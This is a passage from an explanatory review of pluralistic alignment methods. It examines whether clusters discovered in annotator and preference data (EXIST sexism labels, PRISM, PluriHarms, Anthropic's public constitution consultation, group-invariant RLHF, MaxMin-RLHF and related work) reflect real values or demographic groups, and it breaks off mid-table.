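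Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component that predicts people's choices need not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. They suggest checking whether it stays the same when researchers resample the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. If researchers attach value labels to a component, people should confirm them. Value profiles predict new ratings, but less well than the raw earlier ratings do. Sorensen and colleagues leave it to future work to ask people whether the profiles represent them well.

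### Three clusters of sexism annotators

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) clustered annotators by much simpler features. Their data come from EXIST 2024, in which six annotators labelled each tweet as sexist (YES) or not (NO). The English part has 3,260 tweets and 348 annotators. For each annotator, the researchers calculated the share of tweets labelled YES, the share of labels that agreed with the majority of the six, and the entropy of the labels, which is highest when YES and NO are equally common.

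They used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into $k$ groups, each around a centre. They chose $k$ using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separated groups. For English, $k = 3$ gave the highest score, 0.43, and the three clusters had mean YES rates of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.64.

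Cluster membership had no statistically significant link with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was highest for ethnicity, at 0.13, and below 0.07 for gender and age. This is fairly strong evidence that the clusters don't match gender, since the sample had 174 men and 174 women and each cluster was close to balanced. The evidence on ethnicity is weaker because about three quarters of all EXIST annotators identified as white. If that also holds for the English part, the cluster with the highest YES rate, which has 49 members, would contain only about 12 people from other ethnic groups combined.

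The result may not apply to other kinds of offensive language either. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people's beliefs, identities and demographics correlate with how toxic or offensive they find a message. In the paper's own tests on four content-moderation datasets, language models' judgments consistently differed more from those of some demographic groups than others. Even if clusters based on YES rates don't match demographic groups, the groups may differ in which messages they find offensive.

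### Shared values or a lower threshold?

Suppose all the annotators would rank the tweets in the same order, from least to most sexist, and differed only in where they drew the line. Person $r$ would then label tweet $i$ sexist whenever its position $s_i$ was above a personal threshold $t_r$:

$$y_{ri}=1\ \text{ if } s_i>t_r,\qquad y_{ri}=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Raters who agreed about which tweets were worse could still have very different YES rates if they had different thresholds for flagging a tweet. Any two of them would disagree in only one direction, since the rater with the higher threshold would never flag a tweet that the other let pass. If the majority flagged 39% of tweets and one rater flagged 64%, that rater would disagree with the majority on exactly 25% of the tweets.

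Mohammadi and colleagues don't test this model, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Among the English test tweets whose labels weren't tied, 39% had a majority label of YES.

| Cluster | Annotators | Mean YES rate | Disagreement with the majority | Disagreement expected from thresholds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 21.5% | 13.5% | 18% |
| 2 | 224 | 43.8% | 13.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 49 | 63.5% | 27.6% | 24% |

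A lower threshold for calling a tweet sexist could alone explain nearly all of cluster 3's disagreement with the majority. Its members flagged many tweets that the majority passed, but apparently passed only about 4% of the tweets that the majority flagged. If they had a different idea of what makes a remark sexist, we would expect them to pass more of the tweets that the majority flagged. Cluster 2 shows more disagreement in both directions, though some of it arises because its members differ in how often they flag tweets.

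The estimate for cluster 1 is higher than the actual disagreement, probably because some of its members happened to read tweets that few people found sexist. EXIST divided its English annotators into 58 groups of six, and each group read about 57 tweets that no other group saw. If 42% of all tweets were sexist by everybody's standards, a random set of 57 could easily contain from 29% to 55% sexist tweets. Two people with the same threshold could therefore have noticeably different YES rates. This effect is too small to explain the gap between clusters 1 and 3, but it could put some people in the wrong cluster.

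The features also limit what the clusters can reveal. Entropy depends only on the YES rate, so the three features measure only two things: how often a person says yes and how often they agree with the others. Neither records which tweets the person flagged. Somebody who objects to jokes about women drivers and somebody who objects to sexual insults could have identical features. Mohammadi and colleagues considered features based on the tweets' content but rejected them, partly because the clusters would then have reflected which tweets each group had read.

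A rater's threshold for calling a tweet sexist can reflect their values. Someone who thinks it worse to overlook sexism than to make a false accusation has a good reason to say yes more often. But a person might also say yes often because they understand the word "sexist" more broadly, tend to say yes to any question, or read carelessly. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by also asking whether each tweet is acceptable, because someone who tends to say yes would do so for both questions.

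### What models learned from each cluster

Mohammadi and colleagues trained one language model for each cluster in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the cluster's labels, along with some examples on which the clusters agreed and some with the overall majority's label. The models' YES rates came very close to the targets. The second stage used direct preference optimisation to train each model to prefer its own cluster's label to the opposite one on tweets where the clusters disagreed.

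| Share of English tweets labelled sexist | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (target) | 21.5% | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 21.4% | 43.3% | 64.6% |
| Model after training on its cluster's preferences alone | 1.5% | 39.5% | 95.3% |

The model for cluster 1 now passed almost everything and the model for cluster 3 flagged almost everything. No annotator in either cluster had done this. The same happened in Spanish and with a second language model, where the YES rates of the two outer clusters' models were 0% and at least 99.7%.

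This is probably because the second stage used only disagreements. When cluster 1 disagreed with another cluster, it usually answered "no", so its model could match most of the training examples by predicting "no" more often, regardless of the tweet. If the clusters had different ideas of sexism, each would have answered "yes" to some of the disputed tweets and "no" to others, so that rule would have worked less well. The result therefore fits the threshold explanation, although this training method might also exaggerate other kinds of difference.

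A stronger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Adding examples on which the clusters agreed brought the two outer models back to 22.8% and 55.0%. The three models' combined accuracy had hidden much of the damage, because when they voted, the two outer models usually cancelled each other out and the middle one decided. The vote still matched the human majority on 86.6% of tweets, compared with 89.6% before the second stage.

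The targets were also uncertain, because for half of the tweets in the English test set, cluster 1's "majority" was a single annotator's opinion.

### Ratings that change when the question doesn't

A cluster can only have shared values if its members' answers reflect values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used to train language models don't reflect values. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study in which many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. Some respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, and others form one on the spot, depending on what the wording brings to mind.

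They found similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a scale of up to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference, 32% a preference formed on the spot, 9% confusion about the task, and one case a real but unsettled view. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment and describe only ratings already found to be inconsistent.

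PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often the same person rates inconsistently. In that study, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, a person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and were within 15 points of each other in 70.8%, so most of these ratings were reasonably stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. This would be a serious problem for anyone who trains a model on such verdicts. But the finding depends on how they define inconsistency. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

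$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the person's ratings}}$$

A person who gives every request about drugs a 90 and every request about privacy a 20 has an inconsistency of zero. Someone who rates a question about overdose risks differently from a request for help with selling drugs scores much higher, even though they may be judging more carefully. The measure partly reflects whether people judge by topic or by individual request, so it isn't a pure test of how stable their answers are.

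Consistency is also closely related to how severely people rate. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and across all raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unstable answers make the combined ratings too permissive. But if permissive raters hold a real minority view, the filter would remove that view as noise.

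Their simulation doesn't settle the question. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The two halves differ in severity, so we would expect either one to change some verdicts. A random half would have been a useful comparison, because small samples can change verdicts by chance.

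The opposing view is that disagreement between raters is information that developers should keep. Lai and colleagues write that failing to capture this variation in datasets and models can lead to discrimination against minorities or the loss of some people's perspectives. The value-profile results support part of this view, because a person's earlier ratings wouldn't help predict their later ones if disagreement were only random noise. But successful prediction shows only that people differ in some lasting way, and they could differ in their thresholds or their habits in using the scale rather than in their values.

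People can have steady tendencies and still give erratic answers to single questions, so both sides can be partly right. Repeating some questions would help distinguish steady tendencies from erratic answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each person's items should be repeats. Inconsistent answers to the same question would be a fairer reason to distrust a rater than varied answers to different questions. Repeats still wouldn't show that a stable cluster shares values because, as they point out, one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another may consistently take it to mean emotionally supportive.

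In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained very little of people's inconsistency. The filter therefore probably wouldn't remove any one demographic group more than others, but it would still remove permissive raters more often than severe ones.

### The number of clusters is a choice

For the 390 annotators in the Spanish part of the sexism study, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters. Mohammadi and colleagues chose three because one of the two clusters would have included people with YES rates from 7% to 89%, and they wanted each model to represent people who labelled tweets in a similar way.

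| Clusters of Spanish annotators | Silhouette score | Average distance from the cluster's YES rate | Smallest gap between clusters' YES rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.465 | 9.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 3 | 0.349 | 5.9 points | 20.4 points |
| 4 | 0.355 | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |

Three clusters is a sensible choice for that purpose, and it matched the English design. But the researchers chose three because it separated people by YES rate, so the clusters' different YES rates (0.27, 0.47 and 0.68) aren't evidence that Spanish annotators naturally fall into three groups. When Mohammadi and colleagues left the YES rate out of the features and again formed three clusters, the new clusters of Spanish annotators barely resembled the old ones.

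Choosing the number of clusters is a common difficulty. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) note in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* that there are no clear criteria for how many preference clusters to use. A usual approach is to plot how much each extra cluster improves the fit and look for a bend in the curve, but often there is no clear bend.

One proposed model infers the number of clusters along with the clusters themselves. It takes people's rankings of $n$ items and repeatedly reassigns each person to an existing cluster or a new one. Person $i$ joins an existing cluster $c$ with probability proportional to $N_c\,P(R_i\mid c)$, where $N_c$ is the number of other people in the cluster and $P(R_i\mid c)$ is how likely person $i$'s ranking would be for a member. The probability of starting a new cluster is proportional to $\psi/n!$. In simulations,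 the model recovered the correct number of clusters well. For real raters, there is no correct number to compare against, and the researcher still has to set $\psi$, which controls how readily new clusters form.

### Opinion groups in Anthropic's public consultation

The number of groups can also affect which rules a language model learns. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. CIP presented the exercise as a pilot for training a model on a collectively designed constitution, a written list of principles that the model uses during training to decide which of two responses is better.

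*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable ones.

Polis formed the opinion groups from the votes alone. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together. It then applied k-means clustering to the map and produced two groups, with 708 and 386 members. The total of 1,094 is slightly more than the 1,002 participants the organisers report.

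The organisers then scored every statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group $g$ agrees with statement $s$:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 69% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.27. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, and no statement could qualify with less than 72.3% in either. After merging similar statements, they had a constitution of 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

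The two groups don't seem to have been deeply divided. The median score was 0.70, and Huang and colleagues found that most statements had a clear majority for or against. K-means always produces groups, even when people's opinions vary gradually.

But the boundaries matter, because each group counts equally in the score, whatever its size. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two groups can therefore increase its influence, even if nobody's opinion changes. The table shows this with two statements that have nearly equal scores. Each split divides a group into two halves with the same opinions.

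| Support for the statement | Score with two groups | Score if the first group is split | Score if the second group is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in the first group, 78% in the second | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 80% in the first group, 92% in the second | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The first statement ranks higher after one split and the second after the other, although nobody has changed their mind.

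Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The first model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics. This result is encouraging for public consultation in general, but it doesn't show that the opinion groups helped, because the comparison didn't include a constitution chosen by simple majority.

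*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula was meant to prevent that, but it gives much less protection to a minority inside a group than to one that Polis has identified as a group. Suppose 55 participants, about 5% of the total, oppose a statement that everybody else supports. The statement scores zero if they form their own group, but if they all belong to the smaller of the two groups, it scores 0.86 and enters the constitution. The organisers couldn't check whether any racial minority was in this position, because their survey company didn't track participants' race.

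## What do discovered groups represent when they steer language-model training?

The opinion groups in Anthropic's consultation helped select written rules. Other methods use discovered groups during training to determine which responses or whose preferences get extra weight. Group-invariant RLHF divides a language model's responses, and its groups seem to reflect how well the responses score. MaxMin-RLHF divides the people who compare responses, but its main evidence comes from simulated people whose groups the researchers built in. A limited search found no study that ran either method on real people's choices between responses and compared the discovered groups with those people's recorded characteristics.

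### How group-invariant RLHF forms its groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) adapt the idea behind EIIL to reinforcement learning in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They worried that training raises a model's average score mainly by improving on easy examples and exploiting flaws in the reward model, while performance on difficult examples lags behind. They wanted the model to perform similarly in every group without people having to define the groups.

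Their method extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains two networks together: the policy, which is the language model itself, and a critic, which predicts how much reward a response will earn. Zheng and colleagues added a classifier to the critic's last layer. For each response $\tau$, it gives a probability $p_\phi(g\mid\tau)$ of belonging to group $g$. If $R_g$ is the average return (total reward) in group $g$ and there are $M$ groups, the classifier tries to solve

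$$\max_\phi\ \mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)$$

while the policy tries to solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)$$

The main experiments used two groups and $\beta=0.01$. In each round, the language model writes new responses, the classifier sorts them into the two groups, and both networks are updated. The groups can therefore change during training, and two responses to the same prompt can end up in different groups.

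With two groups, the variance is $(R_1-R_2)^2/4$, so the classifier is trained to find the split with the largest gap in average returns. Suppose two responses about tax have returns of 4 and 1, and two about cooking have returns of 3 and 0. Splitting them by topic gives averages of 2.5 and 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Grouping the 4 with the 3 and the 1 with the 0 gives averages of 3.5 and 0.5 and a variance of 2.25. For groups of any given size, the best split puts the highest returns in one group and the lowest in the other, much as EIIL often separates correct predictions from errors.

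A topic or a type of user can shape the groups only if it is linked to returns, or if the classifier can't detect high returns directly. The classifier probably can detect them well, because the critic is trained to predict returns and Zheng and colleagues initialised it with the reward model's weights.

The groups also affect RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Zheng and colleagues multiply this penalty by the probability that the response belongs to the higher-scoring group:

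$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\eta\;p_\phi(g_{\text{high}}\mid x,y)\;\mathrm{KL}$$

For the same divergence, a response with a 90% probability of being in that group gets nine times the penalty of one with a 10% probability. The aim is to stop the model from exploiting the reward model on easy examples while giving it more freedom to improve on difficult ones.

### Better responses, but unexplained groups

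Zheng and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which contain 161,000 training comparisons. They also trained it to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the new method and how often they preferred PPO with a fixed KL penalty. The remaining cases were ties.

| Wins / losses against PPO with a fixed KL penalty | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
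|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method, judged by people | 38.7% / 25.8% | 28.5% / 10.8% | 37.1% / 20.2% |
| Complete method, judged by GPT-4 | 40.4% / 25.9% | 29.5% / 6.7% | 34.1% / 17.7% |
| Without the variance penalty, judged by GPT-4 | 31.1% / 30.1% | 23.4% / 19.5% | 29.3% / 24.4% |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty, judged by GPT-4 | 35.2% / 28.5% | 24.6% / 9.2% | 31.3% / 22.9% |

Removing the variance penalty hurt performance the most, so the groups do affect training. But the experiment doesn't show that they correspond to anything beyond high and low returns. A version with random groups, like the control Creager and colleagues ran for EIIL, would have helped show whether the choice of groups mattered. So would a version that reduced the spread of returns without forming groups.

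The results with different numbers of groups don't clearly point to natural categories. With ten groups instead of two, the method won more often on harmful prompts (47.6%) but lost more often on summaries (26.1%).

All these results are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether the worst-served group benefited. The policy can also reduce the variance penalty by making its good responses worse. With two groups of equal size, this improves the training objective once the gap between their rewards exceeds $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$ the gap would have to exceed 100 points, which is unlikely because Zheng and colleagues clipped reward scores at 5. At $\beta=1$ a gap of one point is enough, and with that setting the method lost to PPO more often than it won on summaries and harmful prompts.

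Zheng and colleagues describe the two groups only as simple and difficult. Rewards in the simple group rose quickly and fluctuated, while those in the difficult group improved slowly and more steadily. The researchers use "groups" and "domains" interchangeably, but they don't compare the groups with topics, users or values in the paper or its appendix. A simple first check would have been to compare the groups with the data's existing division between helpful and harmless prompts.

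Even if the difficult group matched a minority of users, the method would still score responses to their prompts with the same reward model, which favours the majority's choices. A response that only the minority prefers could then fall into the difficult group, and training would give the minority's prompts more weight while pushing the policy harder towards the response that the majority prefers.

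### How MaxMin-RLHF sorts people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives each group its own reward model. The paper proves that a single reward model can't fit groups with different preferences, and that it fits a group worse if the group is small or has distinctive preferences. For example, if a tenth of raters choose response A 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time, the pooled rate is 27%. That is 7 points from the larger group's rate but 63 points from the smaller group's.

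Their method finds the groups by expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing who belongs together and fitting a model to each group:

1. It starts with a chosen number of reward models.
2. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

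In step 2, person $h$ joins the group

$$u(h)=\arg\max_u\ \prod_{(x,y_1,y_2)\in D_h}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_u(x,y_1)-r_u(x,y_2))}}$$

where $D_h$ contains the person's comparisons, $y_1$ is the response they chose and $y_2$ the one they rejected. If one reward model gives someone's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.14, so the person joins the first group.

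The language model then trains to raise the lowest average reward of any group:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy $\pi$ to favour that group, with a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Unlike the groups in Zheng and colleagues' method, these groups consist of people, and each has its own standard for a good response. Finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores from different reward models, but choices between responses don't put those scores on a common scale. Adding 5 points to every score from one reward model would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group has the lowest reward. The algorithm could therefore sort everyone correctly and still favour the wrong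 group unless the developer finds a sound way to make the scores comparable.

### What recovering simulated groups shows

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 and film reviews. They made 80% of the preference data favour positive reviews and 20% favour short ones. With a single reward model, the language model learned to write positive reviews but not short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences were compatible, which isn't true of every disagreement.

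In a larger test, GPT-4 played the raters. Each simulated person followed one of two opposed instructions:

| Dataset | First group prefers | Second group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Answers that a child at elementary school could understand | Answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand |
| P2 | Concise answers | Very informative answers with all the background |
| P3 | Friendly and funny answers | Unfriendly answers |

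For each dataset, Chakraborty and colleagues combined 30 training users from each group and told the algorithm to find two groups. After the fourth iteration, it had sorted all the users correctly.

This shows that the algorithm can find groups when they exist in the form it assumes. The result is useful because EM can settle on a poor solution even when a better one exists. But the researchers had set up two groups of equal size, in which everyone in a group wanted the same thing for every prompt. A real person may want a short answer about train times and a long one about a diagnosis. The algorithm would also have split 60 people with identical preferences into two groups if their choices had differed enough by chance.

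Chakraborty and colleagues also motivate their method with differences in preference by race, ethnicity, age and gender, but their simulated users differ in the reading level, length or tone they want. Finding the users who want short answers doesn't show that the same algorithm would find a religious minority.

How easily an algorithm can sort people depends on how much they differ. Suppose there are two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences, and the algorithm already knows what each group tends to choose. The table shows how many people it would sort correctly:

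| Comparisons per person | Members choose their group's side 90% of the time | 70% of the time | 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 59% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 76% |
| 225 | over 99% | over 99% | 93% |

Guessing would put 50% of people in the right group. If the groups differ as sharply as the opposing instructions given to GPT-4, a few comparisons may be enough to sort people. If the groups differ by only 10 percentage points, as in the last column, even 50 comparisons leave about a quarter of people in the wrong group. In practice the algorithm would do worse, because it has to learn the groups' preferences while sorting people.

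Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how often the simulated users' groups were better served by the trained models than by the original language model. On P1, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A model trained with a single reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% when the reward data had ten times as many users from the first group, and 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, as in the test of the clustering. The MaxMin model's advantage over the equal-group version is small for a test with 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results.

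### When the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it about as well as the majority. This is probably because each reward model learns only from its own group's choices. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 100. A max-min objective gives that model's scores great influence, even though they may be badly wrong.

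Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have some preferences in common. It writes the reward parameters of group $u$ as

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u$$

The matrix $B$ describes $K$ traits, such as a liking for correct or concise answers, and is estimated from all groups' data. The weights $w_u$ describe how much each trait matters to one group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group. The bound seems too optimistic for very small groups, because a group's weights can be estimated only from its own choices. If a group supplied no comparisons, its weights could take any value.

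They tested both methods on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also wanted them short. For GSM8K, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief explanations and the minority detailed ones.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
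|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The figures are the minority's average scores. A model trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. SharedRep did better for all the smallest minorities, but MaxMin did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. In each test, the researchers gave the groups a shared preference, which suits SharedRep.

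Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer already knows who belongs to which group. Their results therefore describe protection once everyone has been assigned to the correct group, and discovering the groups is likely to be harder. EM groups people to improve the total fit, which can favour a mild difference among many people over a strong difference among a few. Suppose there are 1,000 raters. Separating a minority of 10 would improve the fit by 20 units per person, or 200 in total, while splitting the other 990 by preferred answer length would improve it by one unit per person, or 990 in total. With only two groups allowed, the algorithm would split the raters by length, and the minority would probably end up divided between the groups.

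### Less tidy simulations

Two later studies made the simulated raters harder to sort. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers described each rater by the average content and length of the answers that rater had preferred, then used k-means to divide the raters into three clusters.

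The clusters only partly matched the built-in groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443 (1 means identical partitions and about 0 means chance agreement). The test was fairly easy because the three groups preferred answers of different lengths (20–35, 60–90 and 40–60 words).

Using a separate reward model for each cluster still raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, so an inexact partition helped here too. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the original reward model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

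Gopinadh and colleagues call one of the groups the majority and the other two minorities, although they created 20 raters of each kind. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points for the "majority" and by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the "minorities". These differences can't show what happens to a small group because the built-in groups were all the same size.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) based their simulation on 200 "digital twins" of real people, each a summary of one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each person would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another. The twins had no built-in groups. Two randomly chosen twins differed by only 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer a given answer, so their preferences were much less opposed than those of GPT-4's simulated raters.

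Aouad and colleagues drew 4,000 users from these twins, with repeats, and gave each user five comparisons. They ran the EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF with two, three and five groups, but left out the max-min objective because they wanted to estimate the population's average preferences. Two groups gave a better estimate than a single reward model, but the results got worse with three and five. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups had too little data or that the algorithm converged on poor solutions. Both are plausible, and with so few comparisons per person, many users were probably in the wrong group.

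The paper's own method, the sign estimator, did best without forming any groups. Ordinary reward models give less influence to people with strong preferences. The sign estimator chooses scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how confident the predictions are. If individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the average person's ranking of the answers. In the simulation, it reduced disagreement with the true average preferences from about 12% to 8%. It doesn't replace MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to protect the worst-served group rather than recover the average. But it does show that better predictions with two groups are weak evidence that two groups exist, since a method with no groups can improve the predictions even more.

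The people the twins were modeled on had reported their age, sex, race, religion, income and political views. In their main results, Aouad and colleagues report how the number of groups affected accuracy, but not who was in each group.

### Groups of real people

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) used EM to group real people from 1,300 emotional-support conversations. The people seeking help had repeatedly rated their supporter's messages from 1 to 5. Fu and colleagues trained two language models to predict these ratings, assigned each person to the model that gave their conversation a higher probability, and retrained each model on the people assigned to it.

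Fu and colleagues called people the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were 4 or 5, and the minority otherwise. The minority accounted for 18.6% of conversations. They then started the clustering with 20 users from each group. Recovering the same groups would show little about shared values or backgrounds, because the groups were defined by their ratings.

The two models seem to have learned mainly how often each group gave high ratings. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In their best version, clustering raised the score for predicting the minority's low ratings from 0.29 to 0.80, but lowered the score for its high ratings from 0.53 to 0.46. For the majority, it raised the score for high ratings from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowered the score for low ratings from 0.21 to 0.08.

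Fu and colleagues also report that the groups preferred different kinds of support. In the majority, 94% of ratings were high for emotional support, such as reassurance, compared with 91% for practical support, such as suggestions. In the minority, the figures were 44% and 33%. Emotional support raised the odds of a high rating by a similar factor in both groups, about 1.5 in the majority and 1.6 in the minority, even though the gap in percentage points was larger in the minority. Both groups could therefore have the same preference and differ only in how readily they give high ratings, much like the clusters of sexism annotators. Low ratings could also mean that someone had a more serious problem or a worse supporter. The minority might then include many vulnerable users, but they can't be distinguished from strict raters by their ratings alone.

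*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) estimates a direction for each person that describes what they tend to prefer. It uses real preferences from 200 people sampled from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and from 1,029 people in PRISM. But it interprets these directions only for 60 simulated people, because their true preferences are known.

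Outside language models, Zuccato and colleagues found two clusters of people with different tastes in films and looked up their recorded ages and occupations. The 124 people in one cluster were 32.1 years old on average, and the 82 in the other were 26.0. Age and taste were apparently related, but with averages only six years apart, the clusters could still overlap widely in age, so neither necessarily matches an age group.

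PRISM would allow a similar check for language models. It covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries and responses from 21 language models, and it records participants' demographic and sociocultural characteristics (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Researchers could form groups from some of each person's choices, test the groups on the rest, and then calculate precision, recall and enrichment for each recorded characteristic. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely contain such detailed demographic data, which may help explain why this comparison is missing.

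The results would need careful interpretation because of limitations in the PRISM data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) acknowledges that its participants are disproportionately young, white and educated, so some minorities may be too small to detect as groups. Participants also had different conversations, so a cluster could reflect what people talked about rather than what they value. *Drift* (2025) notes that people's self-descriptions in PRISM may not match the preferences they apply when rating, and that each person contributes at most 50 examples.

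## What does a mismatch cost, and whom does it leave out?

A partition can help a group without matching it, as JTT's error set did for waterbirds on land. It can also match a group and fail to help it, since training a model on groups defined by sex may do nothing to close a gap in accuracy between the sexes. The people with the most to lose are probably those whose bad treatment doesn't show up as high loss or low reward, because the algorithms search only for those two signals.

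### When the obvious groups are the wrong ones

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case of a diagnostic model for chest X-rays that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the sexes in the training data didn't help. Later research traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as a shortcut and which men and women had in different proportions. When researchers balanced the test data for these devices, the gap disappeared.

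Alloula and colleagues built the same pattern into four datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the X-ray training data, for example, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it matches for half of each. The researchers then compared up to 15 ways of forming groups, using four training methods. The table averages the results of two of these methods, group DRO and resampling (which shows the model every group equally often), over the four datasets. The accuracy shown is for the value of the second attribute on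 which the model does worse, such as the sex it diagnoses less accurately.

| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
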